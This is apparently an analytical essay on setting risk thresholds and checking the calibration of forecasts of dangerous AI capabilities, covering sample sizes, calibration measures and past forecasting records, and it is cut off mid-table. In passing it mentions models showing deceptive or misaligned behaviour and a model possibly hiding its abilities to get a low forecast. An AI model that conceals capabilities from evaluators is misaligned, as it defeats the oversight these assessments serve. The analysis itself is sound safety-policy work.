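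If developers repeat the comparison with an earlier model at each release, they can also let the total risk keep growing, because each model may be only slightly riskier than the last. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to boiling a frog.

### What a trigger leaves unsaid

Every trigger implies an action cutoff, even if nobody states it. Suppose a company adds safeguards when novices using its model complete 20% of a simulated attack, and that 3% of the models just below that score have the dangerous capability. By releasing those models without the safeguards, the company acts as if its cutoff were above 3%. It therefore treats a wrong release as at most 33 times as bad as a delay, though it may never have considered whether it believes that.

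In a footnote to his example, Karnofsky suggests that a "substantial chance" of success might mean more than 10%. This is a success rate, which an experiment could in principle measure, not the probability that a particular model has the capability. The developer still has to decide how sure it must be that the rate is below 10%.

A defender of capability triggers could argue that a public rule about capabilities is easier to enforce than a probability the company calculates for itself. That is a good reason to use triggers, but the probability cutoffs they imply still need to be examined. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies setting capability thresholds without estimating risk may accept far more danger in one field than in another, and so spend their safety budget in the wrong place.

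The other reply is that waiting for a demonstrated ability may mean acting too late. A buffer helps only if the ability grows gradually enough for a test to detect it before it becomes dangerous. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out a capability completely, partly because later improvements can add abilities that a model lacked when evaluators tested it. Anthropic's rule for automated research lets the company act when it expects the ability, which avoids some of the delay but again depends on a forecast.

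Developers may also fail to act when a model meets the condition. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done so or come close, so companies should pause now. Someone who disagrees would have to call the 2020 trigger a bad one, and people may say the same of today's triggers when models reach them.

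Karnofsky warns that many current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two, and he regards the commitments as prototypes for regulation. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024), published three months later, he argues that releasing risk management practices early and improving them through iteration may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. He also suggests that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause that frees a company from its promises if a less careful rival is about to overtake it.

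### Irreversible harm

When only the average loss counts, many uneventful releases can make up for one disaster. Suppose a developer releases 100 models, each with a calibrated 0.5% chance of having the dangerous capability. With the losses used so far, the expected loss is 50, half the loss from holding them all. But if the chances are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the models has the capability. If releasing that model did permanent damage, the uneventful releases would not make up for it. A developer that would accept at most a 5% chance of any such release could release the 100 models only if each had a probability of about 0.05% or less, a twentieth of the 1% cutoff.

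Some kinds of risk aversion fit easily into calibration theory. The Dutch nuclear industry, in an example from Koessler and colleagues, limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills ten people to 1 in 100,000. For an accident that kills 1,000, the limit is 1 in a billion. The larger accident must be 10,000 times less likely, although it kills only 100 times as many people. A developer can express the same attitude by counting a disaster as a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, which lowers its cutoff from 1% to 0.01%. Acting on fully calibrated forecasts is still the best policy for that developer, but it may not be for one that wants to cap the chance that any disaster happens.

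Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the opposite mistake, which is to treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss, so that even a minute probability of it outweighs everything else. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. If extinction were a billion times worse than a delay, then any probability of extinction above one in a billion would justify delaying, and nobody can tell whether a forecast that low is right.

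### Prediction sets

A forecaster can also give a set of capability levels, such as "below High or High", instead of a probability for each level. Statisticians call such sets prediction sets, and they are guaranteed to contain the true level in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that prediction sets suit risk-averse people as calibrated probabilities suit people who minimise expected cost.

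A risk-averse developer, in this sense, wants a limit on its loss that it can rely on with high probability. It chooses an action $a(X)$ and a limit $R(X)$ for each model, and tries to make the limits as low as possible on average while ensuring that

$$P\big(\ell(a(X),Y)\le R(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of cases, here 5%, in which the loss may exceed the limit. If the developer knows only the sets and how often they are right, its best policy against the least favourable truth is to prepare for the worst member of each set. Kiyani and colleagues also prove that a developer with this goal loses nothing by using well-designed sets instead of full probabilities. For any policy and its limits, one can collect the outcomes whose losses stay within the limit. These form a prediction set that is right at least 95% of the time, and preparing for its worst member does at least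 as well as the original policy.

In an invented example, the developer has three options.

| Loss | Below High | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with ordinary safeguards | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Release with strong safeguards | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| Hold | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the forecaster's set of possible capability levels contains only "below High", the developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards. If the set is "below High or High", the worst losses are 20 for release with ordinary safeguards, 2 for release with strong safeguards and 5 for holding the model, so the developer uses strong safeguards. If the set includes Critical, the developer holds the model.

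| Prediction set | Models | Sets that contain the true level | Action | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below High | 700 | 700 | Ordinary safeguards | 0 |
| Below High or High | 200 | 150 | Strong safeguards | 2 |
| High or Critical | 100 | 100 | Hold | 5 |

The sets are right for 950 of the 1,000 models, which is the promised 95%. But all 50 errors are in the middle row, where 50 of the 200 models are Critical. If another 100 are below High and 50 are High, releasing the 200 models leads to a total loss of 1,700, compared with 1,000 for holding them. A fully calibrated forecast for this group would have given a 25% chance of Critical, and a developer acting on it would have held the models. The 95% is an average over all comparable cases, so it doesn't guarantee the same accuracy for one kind of model, let alone for the next model. Kiyani and colleagues note that a forecaster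 can guarantee coverage separately for groups chosen in advance, but each group then needs its own resolved cases.

A 95% guarantee can also be less cautious than a 1% action cutoff. Suppose 2% of models in the release-or-hold example have the dangerous capability, and the forecaster's set for every model contains only "lacks the capability". The sets are right 98% of the time, which satisfies the guarantee. Because they leave out the dangerous outcome, a developer that prepares for the worst member of each set releases all 1,000 models and loses 2,000, twice the loss from holding them.

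Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, work out how much this could cost. In their model, an analyst recommends an action together with a certificate, an upper limit on its loss that holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The decision maker follows the advice only if the certificate is no higher than the known loss $C$ from a safe alternative. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most

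$$C+\alpha(1-C).$$

In the release-or-hold example, $C$ is 0.01 after rescaling. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the bound is 0.0595, almost six times the loss from holding. To keep the possible extra loss to a tenth of the loss from holding, the developer would need $\alpha$ to be about 0.1%. So the choice between 95% and 99.9% coverage matters as much as the choice of an action cutoff, and someone has to base it on the stakes. Manski (2019), in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, expects research on such decisions to benefit from abandoning the habit of fixing the coverage in advance.

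The certificate describes repeated samples of data, not the case at hand. Andrews and Chen explain that when it is low, either the loss is low or something improbable has happened. They suggest that an analyst could in principle back the certificates with insurance, charging a premium of $\alpha$ for a policy that pays 1 whenever the loss exceeds the certified limit.

Kiyani and colleagues' method for building prediction sets works with any underlying forecaster, however inaccurate, but it assumes that the resolved cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, the method can't exclude any level from a set unless $n/(n+1)$ is at least $1-\alpha$, where $n$ is the number of resolved cases. That takes 19 resolved cases for 95% coverage and 999 for 99.9%. With fewer, every set contains every level, and a developer with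 the losses above would hold every model.

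## Can calibration near a low action cutoff be checked with few cases?

Every position that uses probabilities requires some knowledge of how well calibrated the forecasts are. A developer that trusts the forecasts needs to know whether the errors near its action cutoff are small, and one that follows the worst-case rule needs to know which tests the forecaster passes. Both can learn this only from resolved cases. With a cutoff of 1%, they need at least hundreds of cases, far more than frontier AI has produced.

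### Testable and actionable measures

Rossellini and colleagues want a measure of calibration error to be both testable and actionable. It is testable if people can estimate it reliably from a limited number of cases, and actionable if a small error guarantees good decisions for anyone who acts on the forecasts.

Expected calibration error is actionable because it limits how much a developer could gain by using the forecasts in any way other than taking them at face value. But it can't be estimated reliably for a forecaster who rarely repeats a forecast. If only one model ever got a forecast of 0.413%, the observed frequency of the capability at that forecast is either 0% or 100%, so even a perfect forecaster can look badly miscalibrated. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread between one third and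 two thirds. A forecaster who states all of them correctly still has a measured error of at least one third, however many cases there are.

Rossellini and colleagues prove that no method avoids this problem. Suppose a method uses $n$ resolved cases to build a forecaster and guarantees a small expected error for every possible population. Where outcomes are truly uncertain, its forecasts must then nearly always come from a list of at most about $n^2$ values. The usual remedy is to group similar forecasts into bins, but errors within a bin can cancel. A developer with a 1% cutoff could not tell from a bin covering 0 to 10% whether forecasts near 1% were calibrated.

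Distance from calibration, which Błasiok and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the average amount by which the forecasts would have to move to become fully calibrated:

$$\inf_{g\ \text{calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|g(X)-f(X)|.$$

The distance from calibration is testable, but Rossellini and colleagues show that it isn't actionable. In their example, an event happens in 75% of cases, so a constant forecast of 75% would be calibrated. The forecaster instead says 74.9% whenever the event is going to happen and 75.1% whenever it isn't. The distance from calibration is at most 0.001, because moving each forecast by a tenth of a percentage point would make them all 75%. But a decision maker who takes precautions when the forecast is above 75% would take them only when the event isn't going to happen, and would be wrong every time. The expected calibration error does reveal the problem, at 0.376.

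The same thing can happen at a cutoff of 1%. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have the dangerous capability, and the forecaster gives those ten a probability of 0.99% and all the others 1.01%. The distance from calibration is at most 0.0001. The developer releases the ten capable models and holds the 990 harmless ones, for a loss of 1,990. Holding every model would have led to a loss of 1,000, and reversing every decision would have led to a loss of 10.

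Rossellini and colleagues propose a third measure, cutoff calibration error:

$$\Delta_{\text{cutoff}}=\sup_{\text{ranges } I}\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\in I\}\big]\Big|.$$

The cutoff calibration error is the largest gap, for any range of forecasts, between the number of events and the number that the forecasts implied, divided by the total number of cases. In the example with 1,000 models, the forecasts below 1% imply 0.1 capable models and there are ten, a gap of 9.9. The forecasts above 1% imply ten and there are none, a gap of ten. The error is therefore about 0.01. That would be a good score for most forecasters, but in this example all ten dangerous models could still be released.

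If the losses from the two possible mistakes add up to 1, no rule that switches action once as the forecast rises can beat trusting the forecasts by more than $2\Delta_{\text{cutoff}}$. In the release-or-hold example they add up to 100, so the limit is $200\,\Delta_{\text{cutoff}}$ per model. In the last example, the limit is 2.00 and the developer's avoidable loss is 1.98. To guarantee an avoidable loss of at most 0.1, a tenth of the loss from holding a model, the developer would need a cutoff calibration error of 0.0005 or less.

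The restriction to rules that switch once seems reasonable for most decisions. As Rossellini and colleagues point out, nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. But *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* argues that the restriction amounts to a hard-to-verify assumption about how the forecaster errs.

For AI the objection has some force, because a very low forecast might mean that a model has hidden its abilities. A suspicious developer might hold models with forecasts below 0.1% as well as those above 1%. Cutoff calibration error still limits how much this rule could gain, because the rule differs from the usual one over only one range of forecasts. In their paper on efficient calibration, Gopalan and colleagues show more generally that evaluators can test for the gains from rules that switch between actions a limited number of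 times as the forecast rises. They can't test for the gains from every smooth adjustment of the forecasts, even if the adjusted forecast never changes faster than the original.

Rossellini and colleagues also ran a simulation with a cutoff of 35%. They fitted a simple statistical model to 500 cases, repeated this 100 times, and varied how poorly the model's form matched the data. When the expected calibration error was small, no other use of the forecasts would have helped much. When the cutoff calibration error was small, no other rule that switches once would have helped much. Distance from calibration was only loosely related to the avoidable loss, and sometimes barely related at all. They calculated all three errors from the true probabilities, so the simulation is evidence about which measures are actionable, but not about how well those measures can be estimated from outcomes.

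### How many cases it takes

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the cutoff calibration error measured on $n$ cases differs from the true one by at most

$$\frac{20+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For 95% confidence this is $22.4/\sqrt{n}$. The error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative with fewer than about 500 resolved cases. Certifying an error of at most 0.01 takes about 5 million cases, even if the measured error is zero, and certifying 0.0005 takes about 2 billion.

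Rossellini and colleagues turn the bound into a procedure that trains a forecaster on half of the cases and measures its error on the other half. The procedure keeps the forecaster only if the measured error is below the target by at least the margin in the bound. Otherwise, it forecasts the overall average every time. With fewer than about 1,000 cases, the margin is larger than 1, so the procedure always forecasts the average and its forecasts have no sharpness.

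The bound's constants are worst-case because the bound must hold for every forecaster, every population and every range at once. Typical errors are much smaller, especially for rare events. If 1% of 10,000 cases have the capability, chance typically shifts the measured gap in any one range by about 0.001 or less, while the bound allows 0.22.

Elementary statistics give a more favourable estimate. Suppose a developer clears a series of models for release because their forecasts for a dangerous capability are below 1%, and later learns for certain whether each one has it. A miss is a cleared model that does. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no miss among $n$ independent models would be $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$.

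| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Cleared models needed |
|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10%, with no misses seen | 29 |
| Miss rate below 5%, with no misses seen | 59 |
| Miss rate below 1%, with no misses seen | 299 |
| Miss rate below 1%, with one miss seen | 473 |
| Miss rate below 0.1%, with no misses seen | 2,995 |
| An average forecast of 0.5% is right to within 0.1 percentage points | about 19,000 |

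A miss rate below 1% shows only that releasing the cleared models was better on average than holding them, not that the forecasts were calibrated. Showing calibration takes many more models, as the last row shows. A good forecaster could easily fail the test with 299 models. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, the chance of getting through all 299 without a miss is only 22%.

There is no public count of all the frontier models that have been assessed. One large evaluator, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested over 30 state-of-the-art models in about two years from November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. If it had cleared 30 models and none had turned out to be dangerous, it could conclude that the miss rate was below 9.5%. At the same pace, it would take about 20 years to reach 299 models. Other evaluators add to the total, but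 they often test the same models.

Even this comparison is generous, since it treats all 30 models as cleared, independent and fully understood. Someone with good reasons to expect a low miss rate needs fewer cases to be convinced, but most of their confidence then comes from those reasons rather than the record.

The shortage of cases affects decision calibration least, because it requires only one average for each action. But a developer with 30 cases can't verify even those averages precisely enough for a 1% cutoff. Without verified tests, the worst-case rule holds back every model. Rothblum and Yona's adjusted cutoff does too, unless the developer can show that the maximum error is below two percentage points.

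### Newer measures

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* later improved on cutoff calibration error in some respects. No testable measure can bound the loss that people acting on the exact forecasts could avoid by following the best of all alternative rules, so the paper has them round the forecasts before acting. Its measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, then bounds this avoidable loss, and the error in estimating the measure shrinks almost as fast as for cutoff calibration error. In experiments where the best alternative rule switched action more than once, only the new measure tracked the avoidable loss.

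The rounding is a problem for low cutoffs because it has to be coarse unless the developer can show that the error is small. If the developer knows only that the new measure is at most 0.05, it has to round forecasts to multiples of 1/32, or about 3.1%. The method rounds up or down at random in a way that keeps the average the same, so a forecast of 0.5% has an 84% chance of becoming 0 and a 16% chance of becoming 3.1%. The developer therefore holds about one in six such models by chance.

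Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, avoid bins altogether. Their measure, rankECE, sorts the cases by forecast and multiplies each case's error by the next one's:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i-f_i)(y_{i+1}-f_{i+1}).$$

Neighbouring cases have almost the same forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and their products average zero. If forecasts around 20% are all too low, neighbouring errors there tend to have the same sign, so the sum grows. On average, the result never exceeds the expected squared calibration error, and it is close to it unless miscalibration swings up and down very rapidly between similar forecasts. Chatterjee and Barber tested the measure on four language models that classified Amazon reviews as positive or not, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. It was usually closer than binned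 estimates to a reference value computed from 50,000 reviews.

By their bound, estimating rankECE to within 0.01 takes about 93,000 cases, compared with 5 million for cutoff calibration error. But rankECE measures squared errors, so 0.01 corresponds to forecasts typically off by ten percentage points. Its guarantee for decisions also involves a square root. To ensure an avoidable loss of at most 1 per model in the release-or-hold example, a developer would need about 930 million cases with rankECE and about 20 million with cutoff calibration error.

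Chatterjee and Barber also give a test of perfect calibration that seldom rejects a calibrated forecaster, even with as few as four cases. However, it can hardly detect miscalibration in a small sample. Suppose 30 models all have forecasts very close to 0.5%. By Chatterjee and Barber's formula, the test would reject these forecasts at the 5% level only if at least four of the models were dangerous, while a test that simply counts the dangerous models would reject them at two.

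*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) extends cutoff calibration to forecasts with several outcomes by checking ranges of predicted utility instead of ranges of probability. A developer could use this method to check forecasts of expected harm across several capability levels, but would still need enough cases near the level of harm at which its decision changes.

### Scores that reward misreporting

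Checking calibration can also change the forecasts. If a company or regulator chooses forecasters by measured calibration error, honesty may hurt a forecaster's score. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) illustrates this with U-calibration, the measure that compares a decision maker with someone who takes the same action every time.

In their example, half of the events have a true probability of 20% and the other half 80%. An honest forecaster gives those probabilities, but by chance slightly more or fewer events happen than forecast, and the measure penalises the difference. A forecaster who says 40% and 60% is almost certain to get a near-perfect score, because chance variation is then far too small to make anyone wish they had taken the same action for every event.

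The hedged forecasts are worse for some decision makers. Someone with a cutoff of 30% now takes precautions every time, even when the true probability is 20%. If the loss is 0.3 for a needless precaution and 0.7 for a miss, the average loss in those 20% cases rises from 0.14 to 0.24. Similarly, suppose a forecaster knows that half of a group of models each have a 0.5% chance of being dangerous and the other half each have a 5% chance. The forecaster could improve its score by saying 1.5% and 4%, but a developer with a 1% cutoff would then hold back all of the models.

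Qiao and Zhao prove that no measure can give good scores to calibrated forecasts, protect decision makers and reward honesty in every situation. These goals largely stop conflicting if the true probabilities contain a little random noise, so that nobody can set them to arbitrary precision. Under that assumption, they construct a measure closely related to cutoff calibration error, on which an honest forecaster's score is never much worse than the best possible one. It calculates the error on random subsets of the cases, which gives every forecaster some chance error and reduces the benefit of hedging.

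Hartline and colleagues find a simpler way to cheat, which is for forecasters to replace every forecast with their own average. On all the calibration measures known before theirs, this never worsens the score, whatever the outcomes. The temptation is greatest when there are few cases, because chance errors are then large and can show up in more places when forecasts are honest and varied. A forecaster of dangerous capabilities who wanted a good calibration score would do best to give every model the same probability.

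Their own measure removes this incentive completely. It splits the forecasts into two bins at a random point between 0 and 100%, squares the total error in each bin, and averages over all splits. But it works poorly for low cutoffs, because if all the forecasts are below 5%, then 95% of the splits put every forecast in the same bin and check only the overall average. A developer could choose the split points mostly from low probabilities instead, but a finer check near the cutoff would again need more cases.

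### Milder events as substitutes

A defender of calibrated forecasts can reply, as Abaluck argues, that evaluators can score forecasters on milder, more common events. A forecaster could answer hundreds of questions about such events each year, so the shortage of cases would soon disappear.

The reply works for identifying bad forecasters. If someone's 1% forecasts about benchmark results come true 5% of the time, a developer has a strong reason not to rely on their 1% forecasts about weapons. A good record is harder to interpret, because it counts in a forecaster's favour only if their errors on mild events resemble their errors on dangerous ones. Whether they do doesn't depend on the number of cases.

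The milder events also have to be improbable. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated at 30% and still be wrong by a factor of three at 1%, so most ordinary forecasting questions provide little evidence about calibration near a low cutoff. Evaluators would need hundreds of questions about events that the forecaster considers about 1% likely, such as a small model solving an exercise that much larger models have failed.

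Asking many questions about a few models also provides less information than asking the same number about different models. Suppose evaluators ask ten questions about each of 30 models, and the outcomes for the same model have a correlation of 0.3. By the standard correction for clustered samples, the 300 questions provide about as much information as 81 independent ones. If there were no misses, evaluators could then infer a miss rate below roughly 4%, rather than the 1% they could infer from 300 independent questions.

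Evaluators could need fewer cases if a milder capability always appeared before the dangerous one. Suppose that every model that can guide a novice through making a weapon can also guide one through a harmless laboratory procedure, and that at most one in ten models with the harmless ability has the dangerous one. To show a miss rate below 1%, the developer then needs to show only that fewer than 10% of its cleared models have the harmless ability, which takes 29 models instead of 299. This saving depends entirely on the assumed one in ten. If the true proportion were one in two, the developer could conclude from the same 29 models only that the miss rate was below 5%, and measuring the proportion would require resolved cases of the dangerous capability itself.

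## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Most people, including some with excellent records of forecasting other things, have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best humans, although one recent model greatly overestimated its own abilities. Nearly all the evidence is about accuracy rather than calibration, and very few of the forecasts were near 1%. A developer can learn from this evidence which way forecasters tend to be wrong, but not how much to trust a forecast of 0.5% for a dangerous capability.

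### A biological capability that arrived early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* was the largest study of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons when it appeared in 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI had gained various abilities by early 2026.

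The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this well until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025. AI had probably also reached another of the abilities, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

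The two risk estimates also show how unlikely the experts must have thought this was. If $s$ is the chance that AI would match the virologists in time, and $r$ is the risk if it didn't, then

$$0.3\% = s \times 1.5\% + (1-s)\times r.$$

Since $r$ can't be negative, $s$ can be at most 20%, though medians taken across a group don't have to obey this equation exactly. Now that AI has the ability, the experts' own figures imply a risk of 1.5%, and anyone who still quotes the 0.3% is relying on a mistaken forecast.

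Only the forecast of the date has an outcome so far. The risk estimates will be very hard to check, because the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at a yearly risk of 0.3% and 86% at 1.5%. The 1% action cutoff doesn't apply to these estimates, because they are probabilities of harm, not of a capability. They also depend heavily on safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

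### Benchmarks and capability thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran the 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 169 participants on the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers, including these four about AI.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
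|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across these four, the superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts assigned 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate technological progress in general.

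The 2.3% forecast is one of the few resolved forecasts about AI that come close to a 1% cutoff, and the event happened. But about one in 43 such events would happen even if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated, so a single case is weak evidence of miscalibration. Many of the tournament's other questions were about unlikely events that did not occur, which helped a simple algorithm that always predicts no change. The individual participants failed to beat either that algorithm or one that extends the current trend.

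The correlations between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about the long-term risks were all close to zero. People who did well on the short-term questions disagreed about those risks, so a developer can't use short-term accuracy to decide whom to listen to about them.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the resolved forecasts most closely related to dangerous capabilities. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, predicted whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. The median probabilities were 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. A fourth question, about persuasion, was not resolved because OpenAI dropped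 the category.

The forecasts were too low on average, but three cases can't show much. If the probabilities were right and the events independent, all three would happen 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.65 × 0.3). The Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by giving 50% each time. Each outcome was also a decision by OpenAI. Because the company treated ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence, a forecaster who correctly judged that the evidence was missing could still have scored poorly.

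The same people predicted the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

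Two of these forecasts were almost exactly right and one was too high. The largest error was on Cybench, the benchmark most relevant to a dangerous capability. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents ignored the existing trend and that others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny.

Calibration is hard to judge from median forecasts alone. If forecasters are well calibrated, about half of results should fall above their medians, and four out of five landing above would not be unusual. To check calibration properly, researchers would need each forecaster's full probability distribution over possible scores.

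More recent forecasts have had the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question was about METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

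*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives further examples. In August 2025, Todd, a LEAP panellist, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd gave this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

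Todd chose which forecasts to include, and surprises make better examples than forecasts that were about right. But the article also includes some people who expected faster progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and by one estimate, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress.

### Events that happen early

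Part of this underestimation may be an illusion. Lehmann (2025) points out in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* that forecasts of events without a fixed date can be scored as soon as the events happen. Suppose people forecast in 2025 whether each of 100 capabilities will exist by 2035. Anyone checking in 2027 can score only the forecasts for capabilities that already exist. The answer to all of those is "yes", so the forecasts will look too low even if they are perfectly calibrated.

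Lehmann simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. Until every deadline had passed, this perfect forecaster appeared to give probabilities that were too low. The same effect appeared in 435,259 real forecasts on 2,018 events from Metaculus. Only 35 of the events had happened before a deadline that was still in the future, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. That distortion is small for most purposes, but it is larger than the entire cutoff for a developer who acts at a probability of 1%.

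The biological study is open to this criticism. It covered thirteen capabilities, most of which the experts expected between 2030 and 2040, and people noticed the one or two that arrived first. If each capability had a 5% chance of arriving by the spring of 2025, independently of the others, the chance of at least two arriving by then would be about 14%. A probability that low casts some doubt on the forecasts but doesn't show that they were wrong.

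Forecasts for the end of 2026 have a similar weakness when people judge them early, because a benchmark record can already have passed the forecast but can't yet have fallen short of it. The Epoch AI survey avoids this problem because its questions shared a deadline that has passed. It still shows underestimation, but less than the most striking examples suggest.

Lehmann proposes scoring only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, or asking for a probability for each year so that part of every forecast can be checked early. A developer that wants to learn from forecasts about capability thresholds should ask for yearly probabilities.

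### AI forecasters and superforecasters

Abaluck's proposal for regulating frontier developers depends on AI systems that forecast at least as well as superforecasters. The main evidence on whether any do comes from a public benchmark of questions about future events. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the benchmark and found that expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model on a sample of 200 questions.

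That lead has nearly disappeared. In June 2026, Abaluck re-analysed the benchmark's data and found that the best models were about as accurate as the median member of the public, but still less accurate than superforecasters. To guard against luck, Abaluck chose the model that looked best in earlier rounds and scored it only on the next one. A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, built by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Systems of this kind may explain part of the difference between the two results.

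However, the superforecasters last answered questions for the benchmark in 2024, so both analyses have to estimate how they would have done on newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving systems with a single measurement of human performance. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

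In Metaculus's live comparison, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The AI systems see the price before they answer. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that of 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, none reliably beat that price, and 442 did worse. A system could therefore do well on these questions largely by copying the market.

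Prediction markets are well calibrated overall. *The knowability of the future* examined about one million resolved contracts from four platforms and found that prices closely matched how often the events happened. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the study also found systematic errors in some of the most consequential areas. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) points out that pooling different subjects can hide large differences between them. Markets could therefore be well calibrated on sport, elections and finance but poorly calibrated on AI.

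None of these contests tests whether small probabilities are well calibrated, which a developer with a 1% cutoff needs to know. They rank forecasters mainly by Brier score or similar measures, which don't measure calibration separately and give little weight to errors in small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5% to events that happen 3% of the time. That error adds only 0.025², or about 0.0006, to the forecaster's average Brier score. Abaluck found a gap 24 times as large between two ordinary models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet a developer that released models because of those 0.5% forecasts would lose, on average, three times as much as it would by holding them back.

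The questions also differ from those Abaluck's trigger requires, which are conditional, such as how likely a disaster is if a developer releases a certain model. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI at least as good as top humans at traditional forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the problems that researchers have yet to work out.

### A model's forecasts of its own success

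Evaluators could also ask a model what it can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested this in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two sessions, and state its probability of resolving each one. Copies of the model then worked on the conjectures until September 1.

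The researchers excluded 13 problems, most of which had already been solved when the model gave its forecasts. The model's probabilities implied that it would resolve about 54 of the other 87, but it resolved nine.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
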